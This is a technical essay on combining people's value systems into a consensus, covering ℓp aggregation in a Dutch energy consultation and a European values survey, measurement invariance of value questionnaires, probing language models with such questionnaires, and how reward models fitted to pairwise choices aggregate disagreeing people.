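Here i runs over the parties and j over the entries in the list. The influence of party i is s_i, which the analyst can set equally for all parties or in proportion to population. The number p, which is at least 1, determines how heavily large gaps count compared with small ones. The analyst solves this problem once for the interpretations and once for the priorities, which may be weights, positions in a ranking, or grades from 0 to 1 that compare the values in pairs.

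For any finite p, the sum splits into one part per entry, so we can compute each entry of the consensus separately. For example, the four friends who were choosing between a private car and car sharing rated the private car 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares three candidates for the group's rating.

| Candidate | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
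| 3 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 19 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

At p = 1 the best candidate is the median, 3. If more people are above a candidate than below it, moving the candidate up shortens more gaps than it lengthens, so the total keeps falling until the candidate reaches the middle. At p = 2 the best candidate is the mean, 3.5, because squaring the gaps makes each person's influence proportional to their distance from the candidate. At p = ∞ only the largest gap counts, so the best candidate is the midpoint of the two extremes, 4. Intermediate values of p give intermediate results, which Lera-Leri and colleagues compute with an iterative algorithm.

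Influence matters less as p rises, because moving s_i inside the power turns it into s_i^(1/p), which approaches 1 for every party. By this measure, a country with ten times the population of another has ten times the influence at p = 1, but only 1.26 times at p = 10 and 1.02 times at p = 100. At p = ∞, population has no effect.

### The Dutch energy consultation

In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what mattered to them in its future energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and gave written reasons. The options included letting the municipality take the lead, having residents generate their own energy, leaving the matter to the market, and concentrating large-scale generation in a few places. The designers found five values in these reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

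In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) combined the estimated value systems of 795 participants, giving each participant equal influence. In this dataset, a participant's interpretation is 1 if they consider the value relevant to the option and 0 otherwise.

The estimation method derives the priorities, a ranking of the five values, from both the points and the interpretations. In one example, a person gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. For this person, cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option except the fifth, so it scores 100. Self-determination is relevant only to the first, second and fifth, so it scores 70 and ranks lower.

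The consensus ranking loses detail at both extremes of p. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie at position 2, and the other three values tie at position 3. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness has an average position of 2.14, nature 2.53, and the other three about 2.9. At p = ∞, all five values tie at position 3, the midpoint between first and last place, because the most distant participants alone determine each value's position.

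The interpretations lose even more. At p = 1 the consensus matrix consists entirely of zeros, and at p = ∞ every entry is 0.5. The yes/no format causes both results. Suppose that a share f of participants answered 1 for some entry, and let c be the consensus entry. At p = 1 the average gap is

f × (1 − c) + (1 − f) × c = f + (1 − 2f) × c

If f is below one half, this grows with c, so the best choice is c = 0. No entry had a majority, so they all became 0. The most popular, with 45.2% of participants, was the relevance of leadership to the option in which the municipality takes the lead.

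At p = ∞, aggregation minimises the larger of c and 1 − c. A single yes and a single no therefore set the entry to 0.5, however the other 793 people answered. A bigger survey makes this more likely, because each new participant may be the first to dissent on some entry.

For other values of p, setting the derivative of the distance to zero gives

c / (1 − c) = (f / (1 − f))^(1/(p − 1))

The table applies this formula to the most and least popular entries. The least popular, which about three people marked, is the relevance of leadership to becoming a major energy supplier.

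| Share answering 1 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.2% | 0 | 0.452 | 0.476 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 0.4% | 0 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.351 | 0.5 |

Only the mean can be read directly as a percentage of participants. By p = 10, the consensus entry for a view held by three people is more than two thirds as large as the entry for a view held by 359.

The zero matrix and the matrix of halves can't guide a decision, because whatever the weights are, every option gets a verdict of 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The matrix of means does separate the options. If the five values have equal weight, it ranks municipal leadership first (0.158), residents' own generation second (0.156) and large-scale generation in a few places third (0.104). Participants' points give the same top three in the same order, but this isn't independent support for the method, because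 people gave reasons only for options to which they had given points.

### Religiosity and permissiveness in Europe

Lera-Leri and colleagues also applied the method to survey data from the European Values Study, with 34 countries as the parties. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. The weight of religiosity in a country is the share of people who call religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness is the remaining share. Religiosity's interpretation of divorce is the average opinion of the country's religious citizens on whether divorce can be justified. For permissiveness, it is the average opinion of everyone else.

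These are rough stand-ins, because a weight of 0.36 for Germany means that 36% of Germans consider religion important, not that the typical German gives religiosity that weight. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the study as an illustration of the method, not a finding about European values. It illustrates the method better than the Dutch data do, because the graded answers leave some information at every p.

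The table gives the consensus weight of religiosity under equal and population-based influence. The last column gives the verdict on parenthood by same-sex couples from combining the population-based weights and interpretations.

| p | Religiosity, equal influence | Religiosity, by population | Verdict on same-sex parenthood, by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
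| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 |

When population determines each country's influence, permissiveness has the largest weight at p = 1 (0.556), because populous countries such as Germany, France and Britain favour it. At p = 3, religiosity has the largest weight (0.521). The consensus judgement of same-sex parenthood changes sign at a lower p than the ranking of the values does, between p = 1 and p = 2. The choice of p therefore affects both which value ranks first and whether the European consensus approves of an action.

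The consensus at p = ∞ depends only on the countries with the highest and lowest weights. For religiosity, these are Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22, and the consensus is their midpoint, 0.58. If the other 32 countries all moved to 0.30, the consensus would still be 0.58. If Georgia left the survey, the highest weight would be Montenegro's 0.87 and the consensus would fall to 0.545.

Some of these numbers are less certain than their three decimals suggest. Under equal influence, 17 countries have a weight below one half and 17 have a weight above it. The two middle weights are Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, and every value between them gives the same total distance. The reported 0.504 puts religiosity narrowly ahead, but 0.49 would be an equally good solution and would put permissiveness ahead.

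The interpretations at p = ∞ also have more than one solution. The formula minimises the largest gap in the matrix, which settles only the entry on which countries differ most, the one for permissiveness and same-sex parenthood. The other entries can vary as long as they don't create a larger gap. The entry for permissiveness and divorce, for example, can take any value from about −0.02 to 0.33. The 2022 paper reports 0.234 and the 2024 paper reports 0.159, and both are correct solutions. Taking the midpoint for each entry separately would remove the ambiguity, but that rule isn't part of the formula.

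### Distance is not welfare

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and p = ∞ "egalitarian", following earlier work on these distances in social choice. They describe the first as maximising total welfare and the second as taking the perspective of the worst-off member of society, in the spirit of Rawls. But the formula measures how far a party's numbers are from the consensus numbers, not how well off anyone is.

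Under the consensus of 0.58, Georgia and Czechia are tied as the "worst-off" members, each 0.36 away. This distance doesn't measure what any policy would do to people in either country. Georgia's 0.94 means that about 6% of Georgians don't consider religion important, and a rule that moves the consensus towards Georgia may move it away from those people.

Even as a measure of disagreement, the largest gap sometimes picks out the wrong party, because it looks at single entries. Suppose one party differs from the consensus by 0.5 on one entry and agrees on the other nine, while another differs by 0.4 on all ten. The first party has the largest single gap, but the second has eight times as much total disagreement. Abia Alonso and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, measuring each person's overall distance before applying p. That version would at least compare people rather than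 single entries.

The labels also lead to doubtful advice. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. But people who need ramps may have ordinary value weights, in which case p = ∞ does not help them. The same paper suggests an intermediate p for participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. The aim is to strengthen the value systems of people on low incomes, since low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens, and only about 6.5% of residents voted in Paris in 2023. But raising p strengthens whoever is furthest from the rest, which might be a few rich residents. An analyst who wants to correct for turnout can raise the influence s_i of low-income residents directly.

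Communities can also gain more by exaggerating when p is high. If Czechia reported a weight of 0 instead of 0.22, the consensus at p = ∞ would fall to 0.47 and permissiveness would have the larger weight. At p = 1 the consensus would not change, since Czechia is already below the median.

The labels would be accurate if every party's loss of welfare equaled its distance from the consensus, measured in a unit common to all parties. This is a strong assumption, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues make a different one. They define a party's utility as minus the *squared* gap, with larger penalties on values the party weights heavily. Under that definition, a kind of mean maximizes total utility, so the median is no longer the utilitarian choice.

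This affects how to read their comparison of methods. They applied both their own method and the ℓp method, which produces several agreements instead of one, to the Dutch and European data. In the Dutch data, the p = 1 consensus gave the widest range of utilities, and some participants had very low utility. Part of that result comes from the measure of utility, which squares the gaps and so penalises the large ones that the median (p = 1) allows.

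The scale of p describes how sensitive the consensus is to outlying positions. As practical guidance, Lera-Leri and colleagues locate the p at which the consensus is equally far from the two end results, the median and the midpoint. This p is near 3 for both priorities and interpretations in the Dutch data, and between 2 and 3 in the European data. The 2022 paper found that the same p can give a consensus closer to the median for priorities but closer to the midpoint for interpretations. It gives this as one reason to compute the two separately, with a different p for each if necessary.

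### When priorities and interpretations are linked

Separate computation has a drawback whatever the choice of p. Suppose two communities are judging whether people should carry guns, and the relevant values are security and liberty. Both consider carrying guns neutral for liberty.

| | Weight of security | Weight of liberty | Guns and security | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.9 |
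| Community 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |

The average of the two verdicts is +0.4. The consensus value system has a weight of 0.5 for each value and an interpretation of 0 for guns and security, so its verdict is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. With two parties of equal influence, every p above 1 gives these same midpoints. At p = 1, any number between the two parties' numbers is equally good, so the consensus verdict could be anything from −0.9 to +0.9.

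The discrepancy arises because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, which measures whether the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the community that thinks guns promote security also cares most about security, and the covariance is 0.4.

If the two communities swap weights but keep their interpretations, their verdicts become +0.1 and −0.9, which average −0.4. The average weights and the average interpretation don't change, so the consensus value system is the same as before and its verdict is still 0. Two situations that call for opposite decisions, judged by the average verdict, therefore produce identical group records, and no later step can recover the difference.

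The method returns 0 only because it averages the two parts at different times, which doesn't justify disregarding how much each side cares. Someone who defends 0 as a reasonable verdict on a question that divides people would need a separate reason for disregarding this. Averaging the verdicts also relies on assumptions, since it treats a 0.9 from one community as comparable with a 0.9 from the other and lets the community with the stronger verdict prevail.

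How much this matters depends on the data. In the European study, the weighted sum for a country is close to the average opinion of its citizens. Averaged over the 34 countries with equal influence, these sums are about −0.13 for same-sex parenthood and 0.17 for divorce. The consensus value system at p = 2 gives −0.13 and 0.16. In more religious countries, both religious and non-religious citizens judge the two actions more negatively. With only two values, the consensus verdict differs from the average verdict only if the gap between those two groups changes with a country's religiosity, and here it hardly does.

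The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues partly restores the link. When it combines interpretations, it divides each party's gap by one minus the weight that party gives to the value, then squares the result. A party that cares a lot about security therefore has much more influence on the group's interpretation of security. If this formula had to combine the two communities on guns, community 1 would have 81 times as much influence as community 2, and the group's interpretation would be about +0.98. The weights would still average to 0.5, so the verdict would be +0.49, which has the right sign but overshoots the average. In practice, their method would probably place two such different communities in separate groups.

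### Splitting a contested value

Abia Alonso and colleagues distinguish *personal* interpretations, which may differ between parties, from *universal* ones, which everybody shares. If interpretations are shared, only the weights need combining, and applying the average weights always gives the average of the parties' verdicts. For the gun debate, they suggest replacing "security" with "personal security" and "public security", which is a way to reach shared interpretations.

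In the example, everyone would now agree that carrying guns promotes personal security (+1) and demotes public security (−1). Community 1 gives personal security a weight of 0.9 and liberty 0.1, while Community 2 gives public security 0.1 and liberty 0.9. The average weights are 0.45 for personal security, 0.05 for public security and 0.5 for liberty. The consensus verdict is 0.45 − 0.05 = +0.4, which matches the average.

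Several papers start from shared interpretations. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* assumes near-consensus within a society about what values mean, and lets groups differ only in their priorities. It argues that without common meanings, nobody could interpret or compare the groups' value systems. This is a fair point, since two communities' weights of 0.5 on security aren't comparable if they mean different things by the word. The assumption is plausible in some areas. Abia Alonso and colleagues observe that in traffic planning, nearly everyone connects security with the chance of an accident.

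Giving the value two names is harder to defend where interpretations are polarised. Community 1 may deny that guns demote public security, arguing that armed citizens deter criminals. The two communities then disagree about what guns do, and separate names do not resolve that disagreement. The parties would have to settle it first, perhaps by deliberation. Discussion can produce agreement on concepts even without agreement on policy, but it takes time, is hard to organise for large populations, and can push groups towards conformity or further apart.

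Splitting also makes the list of values longer, and a different action may call for a different split. If communities' weights are combined by taking the median, splitting can eliminate a value that most communities hold. Suppose 60 out of 100 communities give security a weight of 0.5, and the other 40 give it 0. The median weight is 0.5. If half of the 60 mean personal security and half mean public security, only 30 communities give each new value any weight after the split, and both medians are 0. The mean avoids this, because the mean weight of 0.3 for security becomes two mean weights of 0.15.

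### Matching decisions instead of weights

In the other proposed repair, which Abia Alonso and colleagues call *minimal decision divergence*, the analyst chooses the consensus value system whose decisions are as similar as possible to those the individual value systems would lead to. Its weights and interpretations no longer have to be close to everyone's own. In a participatory budget, each citizen's value system implies a list of projects to fund, and the consensus list should differ from these as little as possible.

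Similar weights can lead to different decisions. Suppose a person gives two values weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and must choose between two options, each of which fully promotes a different one of the values and is neutral for the other. Shifting 0.02 from the first weight to the second reverses the decision. For someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a shift of 0.3 changes nothing. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their method implements minimal decision divergence, because each party limits how far the group's weights and interpretations may be from its own. But these limits apply to weights and interpretations separately, not to decisions, so the person with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 could accept an agreement within the limits and still get the option that their own weights rank lower.

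Abia Alonso and colleagues expect a method built around decisions to need more research, data and computing power than a general one, and to be useful only for the type of decision it was built for. They therefore recommend it for high-stakes areas such as policymaking.

In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) develops a related approach for cases where interpretations are shared. *Value-oriented aggregation* looks for the group weights closest to the individual weights, using the same family of distances as before. *Action-oriented aggregation* looks for the group weights whose verdicts on a list of actions are closest to the individual verdicts. Because it compares numerical verdicts rather than the choices people would end up with, it only approximates minimal decision divergence.

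At p = 2 the average weights are a solution for both approaches, because a verdict is a weighted sum and averaging the weights averages the verdicts. The two approaches can also agree at other settings of p when there are only two values or only two parties. Otherwise they often differ. In the thesis's random tests with ten people and ten values, they never produced the same ranking of the values at p = 1.

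The thesis illustrates the difference with three people who each care about only one value: individual freedom, environmentalism or transport efficiency. The only action is commuting by private vehicle, which promotes freedom (+1) and demotes the other two (−1 each), so the three verdicts are +1, −1 and −1. In action-oriented aggregation, the target verdict is the median of −1 at p = 1, the mean of −0.33 at p = 2, and the midpoint of 0 at p = ∞. These targets require freedom to have a weight of 0, 0.33 and 0.5 respectively.

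The thesis claims that the resulting weights are unique for every p above 1, but its examples contradict this. In the commuting example, the verdict depends only on the weight of freedom, because environmentalism and transport efficiency judge the action identically. The thesis divides the remaining weight evenly between them, though any other division gives the same verdict. Value-oriented aggregation has a similar problem in this example at p = 1, where the thesis reports equal weights even though every set of weights that sums to one has the same total distance.

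This matters more in the thesis's application to the European survey, which adds liberalism and conservatism to the two values above but keeps the same two actions. At p = ∞, the thesis reports action-oriented weights of about 0.26 for religiousness, 0.09 for permissiveness, 0.34 for liberalism and 0.31 for conservatism, and describes large changes in the order of the values. But weights of 0.38, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.18 produce the same verdicts to two decimals, 0.22 on divorce and −0.07 on same-sex parenthood. The first set ranks liberalism first and permissiveness last, while the second ranks religiousness first and permissiveness second. With only two actions and four values, the data can't determine which order is correct.

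An analyst who only needs verdicts on the listed actions can ignore this. It becomes a problem when the group faces an unlisted action, because the two sets of weights may recommend different things. The thesis therefore suggests action-oriented aggregation for settings with a known set of actions, such as participatory budgets and disaster response, and value-oriented aggregation for AI systems in open-ended settings. A developer could still try the action-oriented approach for a general assistant by testing verdicts on a sample of prompts and replies. The sample would have to be varied enough to determine the weights, and different samples could produce different weights.

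## Whether the same score means the same thing in two communities

The European consensus value system treated Georgia's 0.94 for religiosity and Czechia's 0.22 as measurements on the same scale. Both scores came from survey answers, and a Georgian and a Czech who each call religion important may not mean the same thing. This resembles the problem of comparing utilities, but here researchers have some evidence. Questionnaires usually include several questions about each value, so researchers can check whether the answers relate to each other in the same way in every country.

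### Where the numbers come from

Shalom Schwartz designed several of the most widely used value questionnaires. In the first, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so he wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which never mentions values. Respondents read a sentence about someone, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her", and rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The current version has 57 such sentences, three for each of 19 values.

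The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) lists it with the European Social Survey and the European Values Study among the datasets researchers built to compare average values. *Clusters of cultures* notes that the classic studies of cultural difference all infer a culture's values by averaging individuals' scores.

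AI developers collect their own ratings, as OpenAI did when it asked people in 19 countries to rate criteria for a good response. They can also use existing survey results. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a goal called distributional pluralism, under which a model should give each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If people in some country avoid the ends of a scale out of politeness, a model that meets this goal will avoid them too.

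### Intercepts and loadings

Psychologists usually model a person's answer to a question as

score = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the underlying value rises by one. Both can differ between communities.

Suppose two communities have the same underlying value of 2 and the same loading of 1, but their intercepts are 1 and 2, so they score 3 and 4. An analyst who averages the scores gets 3.5 and treats the gap as a moral difference to be split. If a third community has the same value, loading and intercept as the first, the scores are 3, 3 and 4. The median is 3, the mean is 3.33 and the midpoint of the extremes is 3.5, so the analyst seems to face a choice between aggregation rules, even though all three communities have the same underlying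 value.

Intercepts often differ because of *response styles*, which are habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others give the answer that makes them look good. Schwartz's scale has four "like me" options and two "not like me" options because people tend to think it desirable to call values important. Translation can also shift an intercept if a word is milder in one language than in another.

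A difference in loadings has the same effect as a difference in the units of utility. If one community's loading is 1 and another's is 2, the same change in the underlying value moves the second community's score twice as far.

If people choose which of two AI responses they prefer instead of rating each one, a community's habit of rating everything high cancels out, but a difference in loading (how strongly people's answers reflect the value being measured) does not.

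### What each level of invariance allows

A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three levels of invariance, each including the one before.

| Level | What is the same in every community | What an analyst may compare |
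|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | Whether people distinguish the same values |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly a value goes with other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The average level of a value |

Averaging communities' scores for a value therefore requires the scalar level. Adding utilities required only a common unit, because a constant added to a community's utilities raised every option equally. An intercept, however, belongs to a single question, so it can raise the score for tradition without changing the score for security.

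Sočan argues in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that scalar invariance doesn't make individuals' scores comparable across groups. Scores contain error, so the best estimate of a person's underlying value lies between their score and their group's average. Suppose two people both score 4, in communities that average 2 and 4, on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7 (the share of the variation in scores that isn't error). The best estimates are 3.4 and 4. With a reliability of 0.95, the first estimate would be 3.9, and the difference would hardly matter. An assistant that made this correction would treat two people with identical answers differently because of their communities, which many users would resent even if the statistics were right.

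### Schwartz's questionnaire in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the current questionnaire on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. They fitted a model to all the groups at once, then required the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts too, and checked how much the fit worsened at each step. The table gives the comparative fit index, one of their measures of fit, for which 1 is perfect. By convention, a drop of more than about 0.01 at one step counts against invariance, though researchers also consult other indices.

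| Values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (such as tolerance and caring) | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change (such as self-direction) | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation (such as tradition and security) | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (power and achievement), adjusted model | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

Requiring equal loadings across groups barely worsens the model's fit, except for self-enhancement. Requiring equal intercepts worsens it by between 0.07 and 0.12, several times the limit. Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that nearly all the values have much the same meaning in every group, but that nobody should use these data to compare the groups' averages. They published only the spread of the averages, without identifying the countries. Differences between the samples would have made comparison a problem anyway. The South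 Korean sample had 271 people with an average age of 21, and the American one had 6,867 with an average age of 44.

Self-enhancement also fitted badly within some groups before the adjustment, particularly in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people distinguish less between wanting success, wealth and power where life is precarious. If so, giving each of the three its own weight would separate values that some communities barely distinguish.

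Invariance can fail across 49 groups and still hold for some pairs of countries. Cieciuch and colleagues used an earlier version of the questionnaire to study about 3,000 people in six European countries, Israel and New Zealand. An exact test had supported scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values. When they allowed loadings and intercepts to differ slightly and at random, all 19 passed. They caution that researchers haven't settled how large a difference to allow, so some of the improvement may reflect a more lenient test.

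Schwartz and Cieciuch also hold that metric invariance allows researchers to compare the order in which groups rank their values. This seems too generous. Suppose two communities both have an underlying value of 2 for security and 2.5 for tradition, with all loadings equal to 1. The first has an intercept of 1 for both values, so it scores 3 and 3.5. The second has an intercept of 2 for security and 1 for tradition, so it scores 4 and 3.5. Their scores rank the two values in opposite orders, although their underlying values and loadings are identical. Comparing rankings instead of averages is therefore safe only if each community's intercepts are off by about the same amount for every value.

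### Whether a failed test matters

Some researchers think the tests are too strict to be useful. In *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) attribute many failures to answers clustering near the end of the scale. If nearly everyone in one country answers 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale, their answers have much less room to vary together than answers in a country where they centre on 5. The statistical model will then differ between the two countries even if everybody understands the questions identically. They add that their measure still related to other variables as theory predicts, despite failing invariance. In an earlier reply, which Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars discard measures with powerful "external linkages" because they lack "internal coherence".

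Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, raise three objections. First, they note that statistical models for answers in ordered categories already exist, so crowding at the end of a scale needn't spoil the test. Second, they reject Welzel's view that the questions jointly define the value, much as a basket of goods defines a price index, and so needn't correlate in the same way everywhere. They think he gives too little theoretical support for this. Third, they argue that using external linkages as evidence assumes the comparability in dispute. For instance, if people in richer countries exaggerated their liberalism when answering strangers, the scores would track wealth even if values didn't.

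The reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), restates the arithmetical point with a proof. If the proof is right, a failed test doesn't establish whether people understand the questions in the same way.

The critics have the better case when the goal is to aggregate values, because scores can have good external linkages and still produce a badly wrong consensus. Suppose five countries have underlying values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a high intercept raises the middle country's score to 4. The scores are now 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. They still correlate with the underlying values at 0.96, so a study of what correlates with the value would find almost the same results, but the median moves from 3 to 4.

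### Centring and anchoring vignettes

The most common correction for response styles is *centring*, or subtracting a respondent's average score across all values from each of their scores. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* gives the usual reason, which is to remove individual differences in how people use the scale and leave the relative importance of values. Someone who rates four values 6, 5, 5 and 4 and someone who rates them 4, 3, 3 and 2 both get centred scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1.

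Centring gives the right result if the two people differ only in how freely they give high scores, but it removes a real difference if the first person cares more about all four values. Normalising utilities and requiring value weights to sum to one carry the same risk.

Centring can also make two communities appear to disagree about values they scored identically. Suppose one community scores religion at 6 and three other values at 4, while another scores religion at 2 and the same three at 4. After centring, the first community has 1.5 for religion and −0.5 for each of the other three values, while the second has −1.5 for religion and 0.5 for each of the others.

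How much centring affects a consensus depends on the aggregation rule. Consider three communities and two values.

| | Tradition | Security | Tradition, centred | Security, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second community | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Third community | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 3.67 | 3.33 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Median | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

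Tradition has a higher mean than security in both the raw and the centred scores, because centring subtracts the same total from both columns. Security has the higher median in the raw scores, but tradition has the higher median after centring. An analyst who uses the mean and wants only the order of the values can skip centring. Centring does not correct an intercept that is too high for one value alone.

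*Anchoring vignettes* can address differences in how communities use a scale, but they make the survey longer. Respondents rate a few fictional people on the same scale they use for themselves. One vignette might describe a woman who keeps religious holidays but ignores dietary rules, and respondents would rate how much tradition matters to her. If the first community rates both her and itself 3, and the second rates both 4, each places itself level with her, and the one-point gap between their self-ratings disappears when they are measured against her rating.

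*Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, which deals with refugee samples, describes two ways to use vignette ratings. The non-parametric approach records where people place themselves relative to the vignettes. The results are only ranked, so an analyst can't average them without further assumptions. The parametric approach uses the vignette ratings to estimate how each respondent uses the scale, and corrects for it in a statistical model.

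Both approaches assume that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to the vignettes, and that everyone understands the vignettes the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for values. If one community thinks dietary rules are the core of its tradition and another thinks they are a minor custom, they will rate the woman differently because they interpret tradition differently, and the correction would erase this real disagreement.

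### Questionnaires given to language models

Researchers also give value questionnaires to language models, often to see which population a model resembles. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's answers shouldn't change drastically when a question's wording or layout changes but its meaning stays the same. Several recent studies have tested whether models meet this standard, with mixed results.

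*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used established tests of sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people across alternative forms of the same questions, but many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent answers on only 28% of the racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19% of the sexism test.

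*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found the same weakness in four models across six datasets, including questions from the World Values Survey. The table gives average consistency, where 1 is perfect.

| Change to the question | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
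| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |

By contrast, *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes that covers newer models such as Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, found that reversing the options raised the mean score by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.13. Newer models may be steadier, but the studies also measure different things. If a model answers four questions 5, 1, 5 and 1, and then 1, 5, 1 and 5 after a reversal, every answer has changed but the mean is still 3. A stable mean is therefore weak evidence of a stable profile across values, which is what a developer would compare with a community's profile.

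Even paraphrasing can alter a conclusion about differences between groups. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a test that places people on an economic and a social axis, in English and Spanish. The researchers then repeated the test with paraphrases made by machine-translating the statements into German and back. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.125 points higher in Spanish than in English. With the paraphrases, the difference was −0.031. Across the five models, a robust negative shift appeared for only one under the official wording and for four under the paraphrases. Yet Mistral Large's answers to the two wordings correlated at above 0.9. A constant shift in the answers doesn't change their correlation, so a model's average can be unreliable even when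 the correlation is high.

Some models give different value profiles when they repeat the same task. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had each model perform a Q-sort ten times, arranging statements by relative importance instead of rating each one separately. With the randomness setting at zero, the average correlation between runs was 1.00 for two Qwen3 models, 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. High stability did not guarantee a human-like arrangement of values, and some less stable models came reasonably close to one. Averaging many runs would give a steadier profile for GPT-5.1, but it wouldn't correct a model that returns the same unhuman arrangement every time.

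## A single reward score fitted to people who disagree

Fitting a reward model to pairwise choices avoids rating scales, but it still combines the views of everyone who made those choices. The resulting score can differ sharply from the sum of their utilities.

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by 10, in units that are comparable between people. Everyone always picks the reply they prefer, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model reproduces this share with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. But mean utility favours B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the choices as well as any model could.

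Noise in people's choices helps a little, because weaker preferences produce less consistent choices. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the people who mildly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while B's supporters almost never do. A's share falls to 44%, and the fitted reward is 0.25 higher for B. But people with a preference of 10 units already choose B practically every time, so a preference of 100 units would produce the same data. If B's supporters were 25% of the population, A would win 55% of the comparisons, although mean utility would still be 1.75 higher for B. Halpern and colleagues note that unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the utility gap, two populations can make identical choices and still differ in which reply gives them more welfare.

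*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

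In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to recover strength of preference from the comparisons themselves. In ordinary DPO, a fixed number sets how sharply people's choices respond to a gap in reward. They argue that fixing this number lets frequent weak preferences outweigh rare strong ones, so MixDPO learns a distribution for it. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from more than 1,500 people, MixDPO fitted the choices of demographic subgroups better on average than DPO. But everyone shares the same distribution, so it can't represent that B's supporters care most. If the model predicts a 60% share for A, it must rank A above B, whatever positive numbers the distribution contains.

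### Reward fitting as a Borda count

With more than two replies, the fitted order depends on how each reply does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one reply gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which here means the average share of people who prefer it to each other reply. The theorem assumes that:

- the developer has unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common;
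- the model can give each reply any reward, independently of the rest;
- the training loss includes a penalty on the squared rewards, which keeps them finite.

The reason is easiest to see without the penalty. When the loss is at its minimum, changing one reply's reward can't lower the loss further, which is true only if the reply's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards must rank the replies in the same order as their average observed win rates.

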